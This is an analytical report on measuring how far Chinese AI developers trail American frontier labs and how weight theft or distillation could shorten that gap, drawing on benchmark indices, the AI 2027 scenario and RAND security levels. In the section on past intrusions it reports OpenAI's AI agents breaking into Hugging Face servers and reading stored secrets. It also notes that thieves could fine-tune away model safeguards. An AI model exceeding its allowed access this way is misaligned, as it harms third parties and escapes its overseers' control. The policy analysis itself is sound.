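# Estimating a rival's distance from an AI threshold when weights can be stolen and outputs distilled

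## The gap between AI rivals and how it is measured

Governments that compete in artificial intelligence (AI) want to know how far a rival trails the leader, and how soon that rival will reach a capability that changes what states can do. The current leaders are American companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and their closest pursuers are Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai. Several research groups and government bodies publish estimates of this gap, usually in months. The estimates differ by a factor of two or more, mostly for identifiable reasons.

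An AI model of this kind consists of its weights, a file of many billions of numbers. Developers set those numbers through training, in which they run huge amounts of text and other data through the model on thousands of specialised chips and adjust the weights step by step to improve its answers. Using the finished model is called inference, and producing one answer takes a tiny fraction of the computing power that training does. The file therefore holds most of the value of the training run, and anyone who has it and enough hardware can run the model.

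Most leading American developers keep their models closed, which means they keep the weights private and sell access through an application programming interface (API). A customer's software sends requests to the model, which runs on the developer's computers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and anyone can download, run and change them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, while the frontier American ones remain closed. Measurements of the gap between open and closed models are therefore often used to estimate the gap between the two countries.

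The public frontier consists of the most capable models that outsiders can use at a given time. The internal frontier consists of the most capable models that exist, including unreleased ones. A threshold is a capability level that would change what states do. The usual example is AI that can replace leading AI researchers, because the first project to have it could use it to develop the next model.

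The simplest forecast for a trailing project is an own-effort projection, which extrapolates from the project's computing power, staff and past results. If the rival runs seven months behind the leader, the projection has it crossing a threshold seven months after the leader does. This assumes smooth progress, an assumption that weight theft and distillation break. In weight theft, the rival copies the leader's model weights without permission. In distillation, the rival trains its own model on the outputs of the leader's. Either can move a project forward by more than its chips and staff would explain, and a theft can do so without anyone outside knowing. Analysts still need a baseline, so they start from the measured gap.

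### From test scores to points

Every measurement of the gap starts with benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored tasks. A single benchmark measures the gap poorly over several years, because models start near zero and end near 100%, and at both ends their scores hardly differ. To address this, Epoch AI created the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

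The method comes from educational testing, where examiners needed to compare students who had sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch fits C, D and α jointly to all the known results. The raw scale is arbitrary, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (released by Anthropic in June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (released by OpenAI in August 2025) at 150. Every other model gets a best estimate and a range around it.

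A gap in percentage points means little on its own because benchmarks differ in slope, which is how quickly scores rise with capability. Epoch describes WeirdML and ARC-AGI as equally difficult, but a model that climbs from 140 to 150 on the index should gain 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI.

ECI points have no meaning in isolation, but they can be roughly related to the "time horizon" measured by the research organisation METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete about half the time. Epoch AI's *FAQ* notes that when the index launched, a 5-point increase corresponded to about a doubling of the time horizon. If that still holds, a model with an 8-point lead can handle tasks about three times as long.

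Existing scores also change, because Epoch AI refits the whole table whenever new results arrive. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 in the data behind Epoch's May 2026 comparison of open and closed models and 161.7 in the data of 1 September, though the model had not changed. An analyst who takes the leader's score from one edition and the rival's from another can overstate or understate the gap by two months.

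### The published gaps

On this index, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. For each day up to December 2025, Epoch took the best Chinese score and calculated how long it had been since the best American score was no higher, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. The maximum comes from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and no Chinese model surpassed until May 2024.

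The gap is smaller for open-weight models. Epoch AI estimates that they lagged the closed frontier by an average of four months, or 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11), between 1 January and 28 May 2026. Its earlier estimate, covering January 2023 to October 2025, was three months and about 7 points. Chinese models lagged by seven months over nearly the same years, even though the leading ones are nearly all open. Part of the difference is real, because the American company Meta was also publishing strong open models then. The rest probably comes from the rule for deciding when one model has caught up with another, which differed between the two analyses.

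The American government runs its own tests through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. CAISI (2026) placed DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model released in April 2026, about eight months behind the frontier and level with GPT-5. CAISI's statistical model resembles Epoch's but is simpler, with no slopes and equal weight for each of five domains (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics). It also uses a different scale, on which an extra 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had more than twelve times the odds.

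DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which were then about two months old. The six-month difference from CAISI's estimate came from the choice of tests. On three public mathematics benchmarks, V4 Pro scored 96 or 97% and GPT-5.5 scored between 96 and 100%. On PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a mostly unpublished set of abstract puzzles, they scored 46% and 79% respectively. CAISI's figure is more reliable because CAISI committed to its list of tests in advance, whereas a developer can tune a model to public tests and choose which results to publish. Epoch acknowledges that its own index has the same weakness, since open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones.

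China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) claims that the performance gap has shrunk to around 3 percent, but a 3-point difference on the mathematics benchmarks above is compatible with a gap of eight months.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates that leading open-weight models trail the frontier in cyber skills by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, on which Z.ai's GLM-5.2 (June 2026) did about as well as the best models of February 2026. The higher figure comes from tests in which models attack simulated company networks from start to finish. GLM-5.2 got only as far in these as a model from November 2025. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such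 networks, and it warns against applying any of these figures to other skills.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) supports the warning. It found that the model resembled OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025 overall, but resembled Opus 4.6 from February 2026 on cyber tasks. The spread is easy to see in two models that several groups tested.

| Yardstick | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) |
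|---|---|---|
| Developer's own choice of benchmarks | about 2 months | 2 months or less (coding only) |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | 5 months | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | more than 7 months | just under 7 months |
| CAISI, cyber | no figure | about 4 months |
| CAISI, all domains | about 8 months | about 6 months |
| ECI, best estimates of September 2026 | 8.5 months | 7 months |

The last row, calculated from Epoch's table, gives the time between each model's release and the day a frontier model first scored higher. These figures are close to CAISI's overall figures for both models, which is some reassurance, though both scales rely largely on public benchmarks and could share their errors. The gap in cyber capabilities can also be wide. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) put Moonshot's newest model well below the frontier in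 that field.

American AI leaders and policymakers had taken comfort in estimates of a six-to-12-month lead, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). It is hard to know which measurement they had in mind, because a gap could match almost any row of the table unless the skill, frontier and rule are stated.

### Turning points into months

Points and months are two distances on one graph. Plot the frontier's score against the date. The vertical distance from the frontier down to the rival is the gap in points, and the horizontal distance back to the day when the frontier stood at the rival's level is the gap in months. If the frontier rises in a straight line, its slope connects them:

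gap in months = 12 × gap in points ÷ points the frontier gains in a year

According to a line fitted by Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering). Models without this ability improved by 6 points a year. At 14 points a year, the 8-point gap between open and closed models comes to 6.9 months, but Epoch measured a gap of four months.

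Nearly all of the discrepancy comes from the rule for deciding when an open model has caught up. Because every ECI score is uncertain, Epoch AI randomly resampled its benchmark results many times and recalculated the scores each time. It counted an open model as level with a past frontier model if the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples. This rule is generous, since a model can lose 19 comparisons in 20 and still count as level. Epoch also reports an average gap of six months under a stricter rule, which requires the open model's best estimate to be higher. The remaining month or so is little more than rounding. A gap of "8 points" could be anything from 7.5 to 8.5, which converts to between 6.4 and 7.3 months, and "six months" could be 6.4.

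The two rules can give different lags for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. In Epoch's May data it scored 151.6, a level the frontier first passed on 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro with 153.5. On best estimates, Kimi K2.6 was five months behind when it was released on 20 April 2026 and more than six months behind by the end of May, because a lag grows daily until the next release. But Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6 ran from 148.4 to 159.3, which includes the best estimates for Gemini 3 Pro and several later record-holders, so the 5% rule can make the matching date months later.

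A drawback of the generous rule is that noisier scores produce a smaller gap, so poor data on a rival would make the rival look closer. The rule is still useful for identifying which recent frontier model the rival might plausibly match, and it may suit someone who worries most about underestimating a rival. For a central estimate, the figure of six or seven months is better.

A recent speedup at the frontier would shorten the time it takes to gain 8 points, but it is an unreliable explanation for the difference because it may be an effect of rescoring. On Epoch's September scores, the frontier rose at a rate of 18 points a year from GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, and at that rate 8 points would take about five months. On the May scores, which produced the 8-point gap, the rate between the same two models was 14 points a year.

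The slope does matter over longer periods. At the older pace of 6 points a year, an 8-point gap would have meant 16 months. If the frontier speeds up again, a rival that stays the same number of months behind will fall further behind in points. To stay the same number of points behind, it would have to reduce its lag in months. Forecasters therefore have to state whether they hold the gap fixed in months or in points.

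The uncertainty about the frontier's position is about as large as the gap. On Epoch's line, the next record model would score about 169 points if it arrived on 3 December 2026, with a 90% range of 165 to 175. That ten-point range equals more than eight months of progress. Nobody has shown what ECI score would correspond to replacing a leading AI researcher. An estimate of when a rival will reach such a threshold includes both the uncertainty about when the leader will reach it and the uncertainty about the gap.

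### Models that nobody outside can use

All these measurements compare models that someone outside the developer could test, most of them on general release. Epoch notes that its figures may understate the true gap because leading closed developers do not always release their most capable models, for reasons of safety, commerce or competition. Anthropic, for example, at first offered Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. On ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, CAISI gave it 57%, against 41% for GPT-5.5, 38% for Anthropic's publicly available Opus 4.8 and 21% for GLM-5.2. Mythos Preview therefore led GLM-5.2 by 36 percentage points, nearly twice the 20-point lead of GPT-5.5, the highest-scoring of the public models.

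The correction is easy to write down and hard to fill in. If each side holds its models back for a steady length of time, then

internal gap = public gap + leader's holding time − rival's holding time

If the public gap is seven months, and the leader holds its models for four months before release while the rival holds its models for one, the internal gap is ten months. A secret state project that releases nothing could hold its models indefinitely, so the public gap is very weak evidence of its progress. The published figures describe the easy case, Chinese companies that publish their weights soon after training, and not military laboratories.

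The relevant starting distance also depends on whether the rival distils or steals. A rival that distils through an API can learn only from models it can query, so the public gap applies. The internal gap applies to theft, because a thief inside the leader's network can take whatever is on the servers, including unreleased models.

### Copying already in the trend

The other limit is that an index score is the same whether a developer earned it with its own research or by training on somebody else's outputs. Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in January 2026, scored 148.2 in Epoch's May data, just under GPT-5 at 150. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 arithmetic operations to train it, and puts GPT-5 at 6.6 × 10^25, a figure it marks as speculative. By these estimates, Moonshot came close to GPT-5's score less than six months after that model's release, with roughly an eleventh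 of the computing power. Better training methods could account for that, because methods improve quickly and a latecomer can read about many of them. Distillation could also account for some of it.

The average gap of seven months since 2023 is what remained after whatever copying took place. Anyone who extends a line through past Chinese scores is therefore assuming that copying will continue at the same rate. The line doesn't show how fast Chinese developers would progress on their own, though analysts often use it that way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival has gained 14 points a year, 3 of them from distillation. Extending the line by a year gives 14 points, which already include the 3 from distillation, so an analyst who adds another 3 gets 17 and counts distillation twice. At the frontier's pace, that 3-point error equals about two and a half months, more than a third of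 the average gap.

There are two consistent ways to avoid counting distillation twice. The first keeps the existing trend and adjusts only for changes in copying. If American companies blocked distillation entirely, for example, the hypothetical rival's progress would slow from 14 points a year to 11. Ahmed (2026) reasons similarly in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, putting the possible lag at up to nine months and including a crackdown on distillation among the pressures on Chinese developers. The second projects progress from chips, staff and methods alone, then adds the full effect of distillation. This is cleaner in principle, but it requires an estimate of how much past progress came from copying, and the developers who know have little reason to publish it.

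Weight theft is a single event rather than a steady contribution to a rival's progress, so an analyst has to treat it separately. If no rival has yet obtained frontier weights, the capability trend includes no theft, and the analyst can add the full risk of it without double counting. If a rival has obtained them and released something built on them, the trend is already higher than the rival's own work would have made it. If the rival is running the stolen model privately, none of the published gaps would reflect it.

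## What stolen weights give the thief

A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model as soon as suitable hardware is ready. The developer can't monitor the thief's requests or cut off access, as it can with API customers. The thief can also fine-tune the model (train it a little further on new examples) for far less than the original training cost. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, expects that attackers could fine-tune away the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests, then use it for weapons development or mass surveillance.

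The weights also help the thief build other models. The thief can distil the stolen model into a smaller one that costs less to run, with no cap on exchanges and no risk of a blocked account. The thief can also use the stolen model for AI research, to write code, run experiments and produce training data. Companies already do similar things with published weights. Ji and Pedone report in *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* that the coding-software company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and that the American lab Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5's outputs to fine-tune a model called Inkling.

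The value of stolen weights depends on the threshold. If the threshold is the ability to find unknown flaws in well-defended software, a state crosses it as soon as it runs a stolen model with that ability, and a few copies may be enough to do damage. If the threshold is AI that can replace leading AI researchers, a state that can run only a few copies gains the equivalent of a handful of researchers.

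### What the file lacks

The stolen file contains the trained model but not the means to repeat its training, such as the training data, the training code and the notes on failed experiments. It also doesn't include the leader's next model, which may be half finished at the time of the theft. A thief who wants a better model than the stolen one has to develop it.

Banerjee concludes that attackers would learn little about AI research from the weights alone. The file shows the model's architecture, meaning the size of its layers and how they connect, but hardly anything about how the developer arrived at that design or trained the model. Banerjee makes an exception for models that were trained on internal documents or that keep learning while they work inside the company. The weights may then contain the developer's methods, which the thief could extract by questioning the model. A commenter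 on the post doubted that current models contain such secrets. That doubt is reasonable for a model that learned mostly from public text, but less so for one trained on the developer's own research.

Banerjee's other exception is an unreleased model that greatly speeds up AI research. In Banerjee's example, a lagging country could steal a model that makes research five times faster and use it to overtake the leader. The thief doesn't need to know how the leader found its methods, because the model can help find equivalent ones.

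There is now some evidence that frontier models speed up research, though by much less than five times. METR estimated that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times, and guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) infers from this that AI makes Anthropic's overall progress 1.7 times as fast. The figure covers one company and involves a good deal of guesswork. Still, a thief who stole the model behind that speedup would gain a research tool, even if the weights revealed none of Anthropic's methods.

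Banerjee's argument still holds in a narrower form. The stolen model multiplies what the thief's own staff and chips can do, but those may be worse than the leader's, and the leader has the same model or a newer one.

Banerjee suspects that anyone able to steal the weights has probably stolen many of the methods too, which is plausible because the methods take up far less space. In *Security Forecast*, Dean (2025) assumes that a tenth of a developer's most important findings from the past month would fit into one kilobyte of text. The weights take up about two terabytes, two billion times as much. Dean also estimates that around 1,000 employees have broad access to such findings and could probably reproduce them from memory. An analyst who assumes that the thief has only the weights may therefore underestimate what the thief can do next.

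### One copy and a workforce

The size of the file follows from the number of parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights, and from how precisely the developer stores each one:

file size in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a convenient example because its size and weights are public. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits each, 2.8 terabytes at 8 bits and 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits. Lower precision makes a model cheaper to run but loses some accuracy, and *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) notes that developers typically store large production models at 4 or 8 bits. A thief stealing a model of this size from the machines that serve customers would therefore have to copy between 1.4 and 2.8 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard disk.

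Running the model takes much more equipment than storing it. The chips must hold the weights in fast memory, with room left for the data from each conversation. Max Weinbach, an analyst at Creative Strategies, told Ji and Pedone that Kimi K3 needs Nvidia's GB200 or GB300 systems to run well, at $4 million to $6 million per rack. That is a large expense for a typical company but a very small one for a state. A thousand racks would cost $4 billion to $6 billion before buildings and electricity, and a Chinese buyer would also have to get around American export controls on Nvidia's latest chips.

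One rack can work on many requests at once. When forecasters speak of thousands of "copies" of a model, they mean thousands of streams of work, and the number of streams determines how much research the model can do. A developer that has just trained a frontier model can run many copies because the training chips are free for inference. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, cites an estimate of "millions" from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A thief gets the same model but may not have as many chips to run it on.

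Ord argues that weights become less valuable to steal if models need more inference compute for each task. When a model uses 100 times as much, the same chips can run only 1% as many copies. The thief also has to pay for that compute, and running the model at the scale on which customers use leading models would cost much more than training it. The training cost that the thief avoids is also falling. Ord estimates that it drops about fourfold a year for a given level of capability, so a training run that cost the leader $100 million would cost a rival about $45 million seven months later, though theft would still save the rival those seven months.

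The argument depends on where developers use the extra computing. Ord also considers a future in which they use it during training, for example by letting a model work on problems for a long time and then training its successor to reach the same answers quickly. A thief who steals the successor's weights gets the benefit of that computing without having to repeat it. Ord expected developers to use extra computing both during training and when running the model. To assess a particular theft, an analyst needs to know how much computing the stolen model uses per useful task, which outsiders can estimate only roughly before a model's release.

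A state that steals weights could run the model on scattered clusters that would be nearly useless for training a frontier model. Training works best with all the chips in one place, but Ord points out that developers can easily spread inference across many sites.

Even so, the experiments may limit the thief more than running the copies does. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario of how AI might develop, describes a fictional company that uses 6% of its computing power to run 250,000 copies of its best model as researchers and another 25% for the experiments those copies design. A thief with the same model and half the computing power would need 12% of it to run as many copies and 50% for the same experiments, leaving 38% for everything else, including training.

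### The gap after a theft

A simple model captures most of this. Suppose that the rival starts g months behind the leader and steals a version that is a months old. The gap immediately falls from g to a. If the thief then advances at a fraction r of the leader's speed, it loses (1 − r) months of ground every month:

gap after t months = a + (1 − r)t

If a rival seven months behind steals a two-month-old version of the leader's model, the gap drops to two months. If the rival then moves at 0.6 of the leader's speed, the gap grows by 0.4 months each month, reaching 4.4 months after half a year and returning to seven after 12.5 months. The result is sensitive to r, the rival's speed relative to the leader's.

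| Thief's speed relative to the leader (r) | Gap after 6 months | Gap returns to 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.0 months | after 10 months |
| 0.6 | 4.4 months | after 12.5 months |
| 0.8 | 3.2 months | after 25 months |
| 1.0 | 2.0 months | never |
| 1.2 | 0.8 months | never (level with the leader after 10 months) |

The formula assumes that the thief can use the model at once. If the thief needs a month to get the model running and makes no other progress in that time, the gap is three months when the thief starts using it. With r = 0.6, the gap is five months half a year after the theft, and it is back to seven after 11 months.

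The speed of 0.6 is an illustration, because no public case exists from which to measure r after a theft. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, so their developers have roughly kept pace with the leader, which means an r close to 1. But a developer seven months behind can read about proven methods and distil models on public sale. A thief two months behind has less to copy and has to train the next model with its own chips, so the illustration assumes a lower r.

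The value of the theft also depends on how the rival would have progressed without it. If the rival would have stayed seven months behind, the theft puts it 2.6 months ahead of where it would have been after half a year, an advantage that disappears after 12.5 months. If the rival was already moving at only 0.6 of the leader's speed, it would have been 9.4 months behind after half a year, and the theft gives it a lasting five-month advantage.

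The gap is also different from the time the thief needs to catch up. A thief that is 4.4 months behind and moves at 0.6 of the leader's speed needs 7.3 months to reach the leader's present level. If the leader crosses a threshold T months after the theft, then

thief's crossing, in months after the theft = (T + a) ÷ r

If the leader crosses the threshold one month after the theft, the thief crosses it five months after the theft, and a rival that had stayed seven months behind the leader crosses it after eight. If the leader crosses after six months, the thief takes 13.3 months and the steady follower takes 13. With these numbers, the theft doesn't help the thief reach a threshold that the leader crosses more than 5.5 months after the theft. One old theft is therefore a poor reason to expect a rival to reach a distant threshold early, unless the stolen model also sped up the rival's progress.

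To see how it might do that, let r₀ be the thief's speed relative to the leader's if neither side used AI in its research. Each side's AI then multiplies its own progress:

r = r₀ × thief's AI speedup ÷ leader's AI speedup

Suppose r₀ is 0.6, the leader's AI speeds up the leader's progress by a factor of 1.7 (Lifland and colleagues' estimate for Anthropic), and the rival's own weaker models speed up the rival's progress by a factor of 1.2. Then r is 0.42. If the stolen model gives the thief the full 1.7, r rises to 0.6. If the thief has too few chips to use the model fully and gets only 1.5, r is 0.53. After half a year, the gap would be 5.5 months with r at 0.42 and 4.4 months with r at 0.6, so the full speedup would save the thief about one month.

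The effect grows as AI does more of the research. With a speedup of ten for the leader and two for the rival's own models, r would be 0.12, and the gap would grow back to more than seven months within half a year. A stolen model that gave the thief the full tenfold speedup would again raise r to 0.6. In both examples, the stolen model cancels the leader's advantage in AI assistance but not its advantage in chips and staff. The leapfrogging in Banerjee's example requires an r above 1, so the thief would also need more chips or better researchers than the leader, or the leader would have to slow down. The increase in r also lasts only until the leader builds a better model, which raises the leader's speedup and lowers r again.

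### Models that outsiders have not seen

The gain at the moment of theft is g − a, so a thief gains most from a new model that is far better than its own. Banerjee doubts that a released model's weights are worth much if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind, but the best estimates put the gap at six or seven months. A released model can therefore be worth more than Banerjee suggests, and an unreleased one is worth more still. The Cipher Brief opinion piece *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* calls the theft of unreleased models the real risk to American interests, because they include systems that companies build to automate their own research.

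In the earlier example, the leader holds its models for four months before release, and the public gap is seven months but the internal gap is ten. If the rival steals a two-month-old version, the internal gap falls to two months, while the public gap stays at seven. The rival would then have a model two months newer than anything the leader's customers can use.

Both g and a in the formula should therefore refer to the internal frontier. In this example, an analyst who used the public gap would put the immediate gain at five months instead of eight. Getting the correct figure requires knowing about unreleased models, and even governments may lack that knowledge. The Cipher Brief warns that Chinese hackers could come to know more about the most advanced American models than American national security leaders do. Those leaders might then learn of a theft and still be unable to tell how many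 months the rival had gained.

### The theft of Agent-2

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes a case of weight theft. It is evidence of what a group of forecasters found plausible at the time. The scenario follows two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. In mid-2026, DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain.

In the scenario, Chinese leaders first consider stealing a model called Agent-1. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that having it would speed up Chinese research by nearly 50%. But the leaders expect OpenBrain to notice a theft and tighten its security. Since they may get only one chance, they wait for a better model. By January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which it keeps to itself. Agent-2 can triple the company's pace of algorithmic progress (progress from better methods rather than more chips). In February, Chinese hackers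 copy it with the help of an insider. They take about 4% of the three-terabyte file from each of 25 servers and finish in under two hours.

OpenBrain has twice DeepCent's computing power at this point. DeepCent's chips are also worse on average and of several types that are hard to combine, so it needs more of them for the same work. Agent-2 is good at this kind of engineering problem, and in *AI 2027* DeepCent is using its hardware almost as efficiently as the Americans within about a month.

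By August, DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain and going at half its pace, mainly because it has fewer chips. Its AI speeds up research tenfold, compared with 25-fold at OpenBrain. The two-month lag is shorter than the formula gives, because the formula assumes that the leader's speed is constant and OpenBrain is accelerating. OpenBrain updates Agent-2 daily, so the stolen version is nearly new, and with an a of zero and an r of 0.5 the gap after six months should be three months. But OpenBrain reached the tenfold speedup in June, only two months before DeepCent. At half of OpenBrain's August pace, DeepCent is still progressing faster than OpenBrain did at the same level. Its lag in months can therefore stay small while the difference in capability grows, so an analyst should track both during rapid acceleration.

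The scenario contains no second theft, and after August DeepCent has to train its own models. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute this mainly to file size. OpenBrain's next model, Agent-3, takes up about ten terabytes, and after the first theft the company closes many of the fast internet connections out of its data centres, so a similar theft would now take more than three months. They concede that China could still succeed with a larger operation, but American intelligence agencies are confident they would detect one in advance. DeepCent would also gain less from a second theft, since a rival two months behind can immediately gain at most two months.

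The argument from file size is fragile. Transferring ten terabytes in three months requires about 1.3 megabytes per second. At that rate, a file the size of Kimi K3 would take 25 days at 8 bits per parameter and 13 days at 4 bits. If developers make their best models smaller, or if thieves settle for a compressed version, slow connections delay a theft much less. An analyst should therefore consider repeated thefts as well as a single one, particularly if the leader doesn't notice the first.

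Since publishing the scenario, its authors have moved their timelines in both directions. At publication, they considered 2027 the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, though their median estimates were somewhat later. In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than their previous model had, largely because they now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75%.

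They then began to move their forecasts earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) changed the forecasts only slightly further. The large revision came in November, after METR's estimate for Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues calculate that a 1.7-fold speedup from AI is five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now expect an AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

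They also think that if an American company trains such a system soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and may be able to steal the weights. A rival with only the recipe would need chips and time to repeat the training. A rival with both could start using the model almost immediately and would know how to build on it. It would still be short of chips for experiments, but r would be higher than for a thief who had to rediscover the leader's methods.

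## How likely an undetected theft is

As of early December 2026, there is no confirmed public case of a state stealing a frontier model's weights. Without confirmed cases to count, an analyst has to estimate the probability of such a theft from how well developers protect the weights, how hard a state is likely to try, and how often a theft would become public.

### What intruders have taken so far

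RAND (2024), a report on protecting model weights by the American research organisation, lists at least one permanent leak of a leading model, and perhaps a second. The models came from Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in early 2024. Both leaks became public, so they are poor evidence of how often a state copies weights and keeps them secret.

Most other known break-ins gave the intruder documents or code, which can reveal a developer's methods but aren't a working model. In early 2023, a hacker entered an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed the company's technology. According to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024), the hacker doesn't appear to have obtained training data, algorithms or customer data, though The Cipher Brief lists details of AI system design among what was stolen. In 2024, American prosecutors charged a former Google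 employee with stealing AI trade secrets.

In September 2026, researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI. They reached its private code, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026). The break-in was a test of OpenAI's defences and part of a bug-hunting programme, Rao (2026) notes in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*.

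Two months earlier, OpenAI's own AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys.

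As far as is publicly known, no weights left a company in any of these later incidents. But the 2026 cases show that skilled outsiders, and even a company's own software, can get past some of the defences at a leading laboratory. Copying terabytes of weights takes further steps, and experts disagree about how hard those steps are.

Unauthorised use differs from weight theft. Someone who uses a model through false accounts gets its answers, which are useful for distillation, but not its weights.

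There is also evidence that states are attempting such thefts. In *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, Constantin (2026) mentions a bug in an OpenAI meeting room among the cases that have alarmed Silicon Valley. Anthropic told the American securities regulator that people using false identities have applied for its jobs, and that it expects more. It also warned that state-backed actors could pressure employees after they join.

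### RAND's five levels

RAND's report is the usual standard for judging how well a laboratory protects its weights. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, then sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity". A laboratory reaches a security level (SL) if it can probably stop attackers of the matching class. The budgets and team sizes below come from Dean's summary.

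| Level | Attackers it should stop | Budget per operation | Time and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | up to $1,000 | several days |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | up to $10,000 | several weeks |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | up to $1 million | several months, about 10 people |
| SL4 | Leading state institutions, standard operations | up to $10 million | a year, about 100 people |
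| SL5 | The most capable states, top-priority operations | up to $1 billion | several years, about 1,000 people |

SL4 and SL5 can describe defences against the same intelligence service. The two levels differ in how much the state cares about the target. The leading states and groups can run more than 100 standard operations a year, but even the strongest can run only a handful at the highest priority. An analyst therefore has to judge how badly the rival wants the weights as well as how skilled its hackers are.

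In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible with existing technology and expected developers to need help from national security agencies to reach it. Its experts largely agreed about the lower levels but were deeply divided about state attackers. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

The latest outside assessments put the leading laboratories well short of SL5. The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Brianna Rosen, a former official at the White House National Security Council, told the newspaper that the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access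 to its internal systems.

The objection matters less for state theft. Faisal writes that Anthropic, in its August risk report, described sophisticated insiders and state attackers with novel methods as outside the scope of its current safeguards, and added that no frontier developer meets the standard of protecting against them. Anthropic and its critics may disagree about whether it has reached SL3, but neither side places it at SL4.

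The laboratories are tightening security. According to Constantin, OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices, and Anthropic has recruited intelligence veterans to watch for risks among its own staff. These steps mainly address spies and disloyal employees. Rosen argues that better protection would also require isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more strictly and giving fewer employees access to sensitive information. Mehta (2026) points out in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that those measures could slow research. A company in a close race therefore has a reason to put them off.

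### The AI 2027 security forecast

Dean's forecast, written in April 2025 as a supplement to *AI 2027*, defines RAND's levels more precisely. A laboratory reaches a given "weights security level" if it has a 95% chance of stopping an attacker of the matching class from stealing its frontier weights in under two months.

Dean placed OpenAI and Anthropic at level 2 in December 2024, mainly because about 1,000 employees at these companies could work with the weights. Google might have been at level 3. Dean expected leading American companies to reach level 3 during 2026, which fits the December 2026 assessments fairly well. In the forecast, the companies move to level 4 only after China steals a model in early 2027. Getting from level 3 to level 5 takes about a year, even with a top-priority government effort.

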